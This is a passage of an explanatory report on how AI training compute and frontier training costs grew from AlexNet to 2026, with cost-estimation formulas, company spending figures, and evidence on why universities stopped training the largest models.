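Larger Transformers also made good use of the extra computing. Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent networks gained little from context beyond about a hundred tokens, while Transformers kept improving with longer passages. Training data was plentiful too, because language models learn from ordinary text, whereas AlexNet had needed 1.2 million hand-labelled images.

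BERT, which Google presented in 2018, learned to fill in words removed from sentences. Its larger version trained for four days on 64 of Google's own AI chips. OpenAI later estimated the compute at about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 70 times that of the first Transformer. BERT set records on 11 language tasks. Google released the parameters, so anyone could adapt the model to a new task in a few hours on one GPU, and many university researchers began to build on a company's model instead of training their own from scratch.

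GPT-2, which OpenAI presented in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI did not publish how long the training took. In the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024), the director of Epoch AI cites a developer's estimate that the training cost about $100,000. A large research grant could still have covered that. The same developer later trained an equivalent model for about $700.

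### OpenAI turns to investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations, which made its finances more like a university's than like Google's. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the cap on each round would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It said it would "need to invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the capital and still serve its mission.

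OpenAI had an interest in presenting the change as unavoidable, but its next move fits the explanation. In July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called that sum petty cash compared with what OpenAI was seeking. Epoch AI cites a report that OpenAI received $500 million in Microsoft cloud credits, about a hundred times the estimated $4.6 million cost of training GPT-3.

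OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of GPUs that Microsoft provided. The run took about 600 times as much compute as BERT and 40,000 times as much as the first Transformer. GPT-3's training text was 570 gigabytes, compared with 16 for BERT, according to *Large Language Models*, a set of teaching slides. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training.

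At this price, a developer could not simply repeat a run that had gone wrong. A software bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI discovered this only afterwards and decided retraining would cost too much.

Several similar models followed about a year later. Ganguli and colleagues list language models of 100 to 530 billion parameters from AI21 Labs, Baidu, DeepMind, Google, Huawei, Inspur, Naver, and Microsoft working with Nvidia. These companies are based in Israel, China, Britain, South Korea and the United States, and the list includes no universities.

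### Scaling laws as a reason to invest

Companies could justify such sums more easily once they could predict what a larger run would achieve. Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss: they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average it over a large amount of text. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that this loss falls along a simple curve, called a scaling law, as training compute grows:

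loss ∝ compute^−0.05

The formula assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each amount of compute and has enough data. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10^−0.05), and a thousand times the compute lowers it by 29%. The loss kept falling in this way across many orders of magnitude of compute, with little sign of levelling off. Loss plotted against compute on logarithmic scales is a straight line, so a developer can train several small models and extend the line through their results to estimate the loss of a run a hundred times larger before paying for it.

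Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws "de-risk" large training runs. A speculative research project may cost any amount, and its result is uncertain. With a scaling law, a company can calculate how much it will cost to train a model to a given loss. If the value of a product, such as a search engine, rises smoothly as the loss falls, the company can also estimate its return. A research team can then show both figures to the people who control the budget. Ganguli and colleagues also mention scientific interest and prestige as reasons to train large models, since a very large model attracts skilled staff and publicity.

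A model's average error, or loss, falls smoothly as the model grows, but its value is harder to predict because a particular skill can appear suddenly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues reply that a company with many uses for a model depends on its average performance, which is more predictable. This argument applies better to Google, which can put one model into many products, than to a firm that needs one specific skill. It does little to help a university, which would have to justify the expense by its scientific results.

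Scaling laws probably helped to keep training compute growing once each further step cost millions of dollars, but they cannot have started the move to large company runs. AlphaGo, Neural Architecture Search and Google's translation system all came before the first broad evidence of smooth scaling, which researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published in December 2017. OpenAI sought billions of dollars ten months before Kaplan and colleagues' paper appeared, although its staff may well have seen early results. Training compute also did not start to grow faster after 2020.

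### How fast training compute grew

The following runs illustrate the pace. The figures up to the Transformer are based on OpenAI's 2018 study, and those for BERT and GPT-3 come from the company's GPT-3 paper.

| Model | Year | Team | Chips and duration | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | University of Toronto | 2 GPUs, 5–6 days | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| VGG | 2014 | University of Oxford | 4 GPUs, 15 days | 10¹⁹ |
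| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 2015 | Baidu | 16 GPUs, 5 days | 2–3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Xception (image recognition) | 2016 | Google | 60 GPUs, 30 days | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | Google | 800 GPUs, 28 days | 2–3 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | Mostly Google | 8 GPUs, 3.5 days | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | DeepMind | 40 days | More than 1.5 × 10²³ |
| BERT | 2018 | Google | 64 Google chips, 4 days | 5 × 10²⁰ |
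| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI | Not published | 3 × 10²³ |

In May 2018, OpenAI calculated from 15 results of this kind that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. If it had doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over that period. Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI agreed that cost would eventually limit the trend but thought the trend could last several more years. It also urged governments to consider more funding for academic AI research.

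Compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, the record rose 1.5-fold, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Epoch AI cites. At the earlier rate, it would have risen about 550-fold. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AlphaGo Zero was an outlier that spent most of its compute on playing games. Epoch AI's larger collection also supports OpenAI's figure for the period OpenAI measured, giving a doubling time of 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented two months after AlphaGo Zero. For 2010 to 2022 as a whole, the doubling time is just under six months.

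Later data fit the slower rate better. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and found that the compute behind notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, again doubling about every six months. Compute for models in the top ten at their release grew faster until about 2018, then slowed to 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so developers could expand them quickly. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported that compute for the largest language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020.

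Better chips explain only part of this growth. Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48% of the growth in compute for the largest runs since about 2018 to more chips, and developers have also trained for longer. Compute that doubles every six months grows about a million-fold in ten years, while chips that double in speed every two years become 32 times faster. A laboratory that spent the same amount on new chips each year would therefore have fallen behind by a factor of about 33,000 in a decade.

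## What a frontier training run costs

Developers closed the gap between compute growth and chip progress by spending more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates two costs for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The acquisition cost, which is the price of buying all the hardware the run needed, was about $800 million. The amortised cost, which counts only the part of the hardware's value that the run used up, plus the electricity, was about $40 million.

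### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

The calculation starts with a single chip. An A100, the Nvidia chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, cost $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server, with its processors, memory and internal links, multiplies that by about 1.66, and the network that joins the servers multiplies it again by 1.23:

acquisition cost = chip price × 1.66 × 1.23 × number of chips

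A chip loses value even if it never breaks, because newer chips do more arithmetic for the same money. Cottier and colleagues set this depreciation at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which GPUs have improved in arithmetic per dollar. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip keeps 10^−0.14, or 72%, of its value after one year and about half after two:

value at start of run = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since delivery)

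They leave out breakdowns because Nvidia replaces faulty chips under warranty. Failures are also fairly rare. The BLOOM project lost one or two of its 384 A100s a week, and even if none could be repaired, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years.

The run then uses up part of the remaining value. Over a short period the loss is nearly proportional to time, at 0.14 × ln 10, or about 32%, a year. This approximation is convenient because outsiders can often estimate a run's chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) without knowing either number separately. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

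amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = chip-hours × maximum power per chip × share of maximum drawn × data-centre overhead × electricity price

GPUs draw about 75% of their maximum power on average during training, and cooling and power distribution add about 10% in the data centres of the largest companies.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, which was released in May 2020. In the cost model, buyers receive a new GPU 90 days after its release, which puts delivery in August 2020. OpenAI finished training in August 2022 after about three months, so the run began about 1.75 years after delivery. The table shows the rest of the calculation, which uses round figures of 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

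| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip, with server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Number of chips | $800 million ÷ $30,600 | about 26,000 |
| Value per chip at start | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | $17,400 |
| Chip-hours | 26,000 × 2,190 hours | 57 million |
| Amortised hardware cost | $17,400 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 | about $37 million |
| Energy cost | 57 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | about $3 million |
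| Total | | about $40 million |

Estimates of acquisition costs for GPU clusters are generally accurate to within a factor of two, but the 90% range for amortised costs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Most of the uncertainty comes from chip prices and chip-hours. The depreciation rate has a smaller effect, because faster depreciation lowers the hardware's value at the start of the run but also uses up a larger share of that value during the run. Doubling the rate would raise GPT-4's hardware cost only from about $37 million to $42 million.

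Two developers have published enough cost data to check the amortised method. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, records a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, while the method gives $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the project's budget comes to about $1.2 million, against an estimate of $0.8–0.9 million. Both estimates were too low, so GPT-4 may well have cost more than $40 million.

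### Why the purchase price is the barrier

A developer can train a model like GPT-4 for $40 million only if it already has access to an $800 million cluster of 26,000 chips. It needs all the chips at once because training on a twentieth of them would take five years, far longer than a run can usefully last.

By the formula, the cluster had lost about $345 million of its value before the GPT-4 run began and was still worth more than $400 million when the run ended. The amortised cost of GPT-4 excludes both sums, on the assumption that the chips do other useful work before and after the run. That assumption is reasonable for a company that trains one model after another and serves millions of users in between. An organisation that wanted to train a single model would have to resell the cluster or leave it idle. It would also have to finance the purchase, and the estimates leave out interest.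 At 8% a year, three months' interest on hardware worth $455 million adds $9 million.

Developers that rent chips avoid buying them, but the owner charges for the risk that the chips will sit idle. Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at public cloud rates for customers who commit to three years, and the costs were about twice as high on average. They consider these figures too high for most frontier developers, which own their chips or negotiate private rates.

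Shorter commitments can cost more still. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing for the third quarter of 2026 that the $5.0 billion of computing it bought under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It plans to replace the short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Its commitments have reached about $895 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Getting a good hourly rate therefore requires a credible promise to keep paying for years, which few organisations can make.

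The cost of entry has also risen since GPT-4. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Training Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, took about 35 megawatts, but the power needed for the largest runs has grown 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a single run would need a gigawatt in 2028.

### Chips, electricity and staff

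On average, chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. Google has a cost advantage because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't pay another company's profit margin on the finished product. Google does not sell TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what one costs the company. They took the geometric mean of an estimate of its manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. The result was about $5,000, a third of the price of an A100, which helps to explain why they put Gemini Ultra's run at only $30 million.

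Developing a model also takes people and experiments. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of the whole project. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to cover experiments and failed attempts. For the researchers, engineers and managers they calculated:

staff cost = contributors × share of working time × annual pay × years of development

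OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 284 contributors. If each spent a fifth of their time on the model, which is the median assumption, they did the work of 57 full-time employees. At a median of $330,000 per full-time employee, including benefits and company shares, that work would cost about $19 million a year.

Equity makes a large difference to the breakdown. The ranges below cover the four models:

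| Part of development cost | Including equity | Excluding equity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, which had 941 listed contributors and cheap chips, and it is probably too high. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284, but the staff share hardly changed.

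Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run, but a developer may still struggle to get enough of it. A company that can easily pay for 35 megawatts may wait years for a grid connection that can supply a gigawatt.

### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues applied their method to 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. From 2016 to 2023 the amortised cost rose 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. The growth rate is 2.5-fold a year when measured by either cloud prices or acquisition costs, and excluding models trained on Google's chips raises the amortised figure to about threefold. The growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single run, because an error that makes every estimate too low by the same factor does not change the growth rate.

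If training costs grow 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, they will reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027. This is the basis for the forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by then. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

All known training runs have so far cost well under $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Grok 4, cost $490 million and took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $25 million, or 5% of the total. Grok 4 cost more than the trend, which gives about $310 million for July 2025, the month xAI released it.

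In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced an 18-fold rise. Either costs have grown more slowly than that or the database lacks the most expensive runs. Missing runs probably explain at least part of the gap, since several leading companies now disclose very little about how they train their models.

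### The research bill behind the final run

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 23% of MiniMax's and 12% of Z.ai's. OpenAI's research computing cost about $5 billion that year, including about $500 million for the final runs of all the models it released. MiniMax's cost $141 million and Z.ai's $216 million over twelve months.

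The two Chinese companies disclosed their research computing when they listed on the stock exchange, but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu worked this out from the models' training compute:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in use. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s at 25% utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Neither utilisation nor price is known exactly. With utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3.00, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because research comes some months before release.

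If final runs take 10% of the research computing budget, the whole budget is ten times their cost, far above the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used. The lower factor rests largely on single projects from 2020 to 2022. Smaller models took about 63% of the BLOOM project's compute, and the developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers do, including basic research and models it never releases. Their figure is the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, while the lower factor is closer to the cost of building one model from ideas that others have already tested.

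A company that follows the leaders can skip some of the search by reading their papers, studying how their models behave, training on the models' outputs or concentrating on what it knows to be possible. If followers save much this way, final runs should take up a larger part of their research spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The saving is plausible, but it can't be measured from three companies with wide margins of error.

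### What companies now spend on computing

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grew fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

These bills cover inference as well as training, and customers now pay for much of the computing. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for the quarter at $9.863 billion, 56% of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses that Nolan reports. Revenue was $17.0 billion, 1.72 times the computing expense. The ratio was 2.08 in the previous quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the expensive short-term computing and on $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

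Epoch AI has broken down three companies' spending for 2025. The figures for Anthropic rely on press reports and are less certain than those for the other two companies, which come from stock-market filings.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
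| Inference computing | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included under staff | 27% | 15% |

Research computing was the largest expense at all three companies. Staff made up a smaller share of spending than in most of the projects Cottier and colleagues examined, though the comparison is loose because company spending also includes inference and marketing. Comparing staff costs with research computing alone still gives 25% at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the range for the four earlier models, so computing may now account for a somewhat larger share of costs.

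### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Frontier training runs are getting more expensive, but training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. The estimated cost of training GPT-2 or an equivalent model fell from about $100,000 in 2019 to about $700 by 2024, a drop of about 140-fold in five years, or 2.7-fold a year.

Cheaper arithmetic explains only part of the fall. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold in five years. The remaining factor of nearly 30 must have come from other improvements, such as lower-precision arithmetic, software that keeps the chips busier, and better data and training methods.

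Changes in hardware and rental prices alone have made GPT-3 about ten times cheaper to train. The $4.6 million run would have cost less than $500,000 on H100s at 2024 rental prices. *AI's Never Just One Thing* puts the cost of training some models that are still widely used, including BERT and OpenAI's image and speech models CLIP and Whisper, at a few thousand dollars at most today. This is consistent with a simple calculation for BERT, whose 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP would take about 350 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed and cost roughly $700.

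Prices for using a model of fixed ability have fallen even faster. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that the price of a million tokens from a model at GPT-3's level fell from $60 in 2021 to six cents in 2024, or tenfold each year. Because these are selling prices, competition may account for some of the fall. Anthropic's accounts show that in the quarter when its computing bill reached nearly $10 billion, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

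The two trends are compatible because the computing cost of a run has two parts:

cost = amount of compute × price per FLOP

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability drops quickly, because the price per FLOP falls and better methods reduce the compute needed. Frontier runs still become more expensive, because developers increase compute faster than the price falls. The compute of the largest runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year and their cost 2.4-fold, which implies that the price per FLOP fell by a factor of about 1.75 a year. This is faster than the 1.4-fold annual improvement on which the depreciation rate is based, probably in part because that figure leaves out the gains from lower-precision arithmetic.

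Developers could keep these savings, but a company that did so would soon fall behind competitors with better models. Under the scaling law for language models, even a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss only modestly, so staying ahead takes very large increases. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in the use of AI, where computing gets cheaper but people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's consumption of coal.

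An organisation with a tenth of a leading developer's budget can therefore eventually match today's best models. If the cost of matching them fell 2.7-fold a year, as it did for GPT-2, this would take a little over two years. This estimate is rough, because GPT-2 is small enough to train on one machine and its design was public, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of chips and its developer keeps many of the details secret. If costs at the frontier kept rising 2.4-fold a year, the leaders would by then be paying more than seven times as much for a run, and the organisation's budget, if unchanged, would have fallen from a tenth of theirs to about one seventy-fifth.

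## Why universities did not keep up

The simplest explanation is that universities could not afford the chips, and spending figures support this for recent models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a US computing department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in 2025. GPT-4's training run used up about $40 million of hardware and electricity, and buying the cluster would have taken nearly 18 years of that department's research spending.

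But companies took the lead in large runs years before the runs cost that much. AlphaGo, for example, needed only 50 GPUs. Other differences could each have lowered the academic share. Companies had more engineers, hired many of the new AI graduates, held private data and could sell what they built, while many academics preferred questions that did not need a large run.

### What academics have and what it can train

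Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware that research teams reported at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with a company author had hardware about five times as powerful on average, and about 30% of them had more than the best-equipped academic team. The sample size is unclear because the chart's caption gives 2,333 papers, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519.

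For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time on a single project. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines. One American college had four gaming cards in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. The survey spread through social media and word of mouth, so it may have attracted people who were unhappy with their hardware.

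Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long well-known models would take to train on such hardware. They timed a few training steps on each machine and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original run. They also tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, such as dividing the data structures used in training among the GPUs, or discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. These methods require extra work but free memory for larger batches. The best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the default ones. The table shows the resulting times for Pythia, a family of openly documented language models.

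| Machine and approximate price | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 RTX 3090 gaming cards, $13,000 | 77 days | 485 days | 1,769 days |
| 4 A100s, $85,000 | 18 days | 71 days | 170 days |
| 8 A100s, $160,000 | 9 days | 35 days | 77 days |
| 8 H100s, $250,000 | 4 days | 15 days | 32 days |

A university group with one good machine can therefore train a model with a few billion parameters, but nothing close to a frontier model. Even if memory were no obstacle, training GPT-3 on eight H100s would take about three years, and training Grok 4 would take about 5,000 years.

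Few company researchers have frontier hardware either. Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed natural language processing researchers in universities and companies for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). About 62% of respondents had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and only 2.2% had access to 1,000 or more. Access also varied widely within each sector.

Academics want more computing power than they have. Demand for GPUs on Canada's national platform for academic computing grew 25-fold from 2013 to the early 2020s, and the platform could meet only about 20% of that demand. The real shortfall may be smaller, since researchers who expect their requests to be cut have a reason to ask for more than they need.

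### A natural experiment around 2012

These figures show a shortage, but not its effects. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tried to measure how the rise of deep learning changed who publishes AI research. They treated AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a shock, because few researchers had expected it.

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences covered AI, which deep learning transformed, and the other 47 covered subjects that it affected much less, such as algorithms and mobile computing. For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as large technology firms or universities ranked 201 to 300 in the QS World University Rankings.

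They then estimated how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences without deep learning. Their method, generalised synthetic control, first finds the trends that the 47 other conferences have in common. It uses each AI conference's record before 2012 to estimate how closely that conference follows each trend, and then projects the conference forward:

predicted papers = conference's usual level + effect of the year + effect of conference size + sum of (conference's sensitivity to a trend × that trend)

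effect of deep learning = actual papers − predicted papers

Large technology firms published about 44 more papers per AI conference per year than predicted, and the top 50 universities about 40 more. Universities ranked 51 to 200 showed no clear change. Those ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about six fewer. (One passage gives eight for the 201–300 group, but the main table and checks with other rankings give about 14.)

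Two tests support the method. Ahmed and Wahed treated software-engineering conferences as if deep learning had affected them, and found no effect on technology firms' papers there. They also moved the assumed start of deep learning's effect to 2009 and found no effect between then and 2012. The size of the changes depends on how papers are counted. When Ahmed and Wahed divided credit for each paper among its authors, the top universities' gain fell to 18 papers, and universities ranked 51 to 200 also showed a loss.

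The study makes a good case that deep learning changed who published at AI conferences. It cannot show that the cost of computing was the reason, because deep learning also made large datasets more valuable, set off a competition for graduates and gave companies a reason to invest. In these data, a firm that published more because it hired more graduates would look the same as one that published more because it bought more chips.

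Ahmed and Wahed offer two further pieces of evidence about computing, but neither is conclusive. The number of papers from companies rose along with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used for well-known models. But there is only one estimate per year, and hiring and investment rose over the same years. Abstracts from one AI conference also show that lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and computational cost, while firms wrote more about deep learning. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of people who knew the new methods would produce this pattern.

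The study also measures papers, not training runs. The top 50 universities gained almost as many papers as the technology firms did during the years when universities lost their lead in large models. Many of the new papers were joint work. Each year, companies added about 41 joint papers with universities per conference and only eight papers on their own.

### What researchers say holds them back

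*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States and found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about compute. About 90% rated specialised knowledge or skill as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and about a fifth would first buy computing power. They had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

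Academics reported about as many GPU-hours as company researchers for their most compute-intensive project. This can be consistent with the fivefold gap at NeurIPS because GPUs differ in speed. An RTX 3090 performs up to 70 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an A100 up to 310 trillion, so equal hours can hide a fourfold difference in computation. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in papers on foundation models, the large models that others adapt to many tasks. The typical paper used four GPUs, with no strong difference between universities and companies, but companies dominated the group with the highest total speed. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it had used.

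The heaviest users of compute gave Gelles and colleagues different answers from the average respondent. They worried most about future shortages, and the academics among them worried more than any other group. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans for lack of compute and to call compute an important factor in leaving academia. Anyone at a university who might attempt a large training run is a heavy user, so this group's answers matter more for the academic share than the average answer does.

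Researchers also adapt to what they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who works this way will rarely reject a project for lack of compute, even if the shortage has shaped their entire career. The survey dates from mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the mailing lists answered. It is good evidence that most AI researchers did not regard compute as their main problem at the time, but it does little to explain why universities stopped training the largest models.

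### Engineers and data

Besiroglu and colleagues name both money and engineering skill as likely reasons universities fell behind, but they did not measure the effect of either. A large cluster needs dedicated staff, whereas PhD students usually work alone or in small teams. The researchers also found that prominent company papers on language often deal with engineering problems, such as dividing training among chips or keeping it stable, while prominent academic papers seldom do.

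Some of Gelles and colleagues' respondents worried that they could not use a national computing facility without technical staff to help them move their work to it. But when asked what the government should provide, only 148 respondents chose technical staff, while 268 chose computing and 325 chose grants, which can pay for either.

The shortages of engineers and chips are hard to separate. Universities need money for both, and researchers who have only used four GPUs have had no chance to learn how to run a thousand. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that academics lack experience with larger-scale training, and only 17% of their respondents had trained even models of less than a billion parameters from scratch.

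Private data is a weaker explanation for the best-known large runs. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and GPT-3 learned largely from public web text. Private data probably mattered more for search engines and recommendation systems, which published lists of models mostly leave out. The respondents who reported data problems to Gelles and colleagues mostly wanted clean, well-maintained datasets, which small projects also need.

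### Where the graduates and professors went

In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies' hiring of AI professors rose eightfold from 2006, though from a low base. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count showing that large firms hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, about 12 a year.

Stanford HAI gives yearly numbers for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. The last column shows industry's share of the graduates who went into industry, academia or government.

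| Year | To industry | To academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 66% |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 65% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Industry's share of graduates was about the same in 2012, when universities still trained most large models, as in 2017, when company teams took the lead. The share varies erratically from year to year, but the three-year averages are also similar, at 62% for 2012 to 2014 and 65% for 2015 to 2017. A sudden loss of graduates therefore does not explain when companies took the lead. Hiring may still have contributed, because companies accumulated experienced people year after year and the numbers do not show whether they attracted the best ones.

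Since 2022 the trend has partly reversed. Companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, but the number who went into academia nearly doubled. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported fears of an academic "brain drain", which Stanford HAI now disputes, citing these figures. About two-thirds of graduates still go to companies. The additional academics have not brought large training runs back to universities, though it is too early to expect much. Academic institutions working alone produced only about 1% of notable models in 2025.

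Figures for computing as a whole show less change. The Computing Research Association, which surveys North American departments, found that 60.4% of new computing PhDs went into industry in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. According to its *Faculty Growth & Attrition* page, moves to industry made up only 7.5% of the faculty losses reported in 2025, while retirements and moves to other universities made up 77%. Even so, the association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% that year and the number of full professors by 5.4%. None of these figures separates AI from the rest of computing, so they cannot show whether AI professors still leave for companies at the earlier rate.

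### Academics' choice of questions

Universities may also have trained few large models because academics who wanted citations had little reason to spend years raising money for a cluster. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao et al., 2026) examined papers from three leading language conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that stated their hardware, the best-equipped fifth had 84 to 90% of the total computing capability but received only 27 to 32% of the citations. Having ten times the hardware was associated with a citation rank just 3.5 percentile points higher.

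Chen and colleagues also found that papers with company authors reported more hardware than other papers on the same topic from the same year and conference. Choice of topic therefore cannot explain the whole gap, although researchers on one topic can still choose methods that need more or less hardware.

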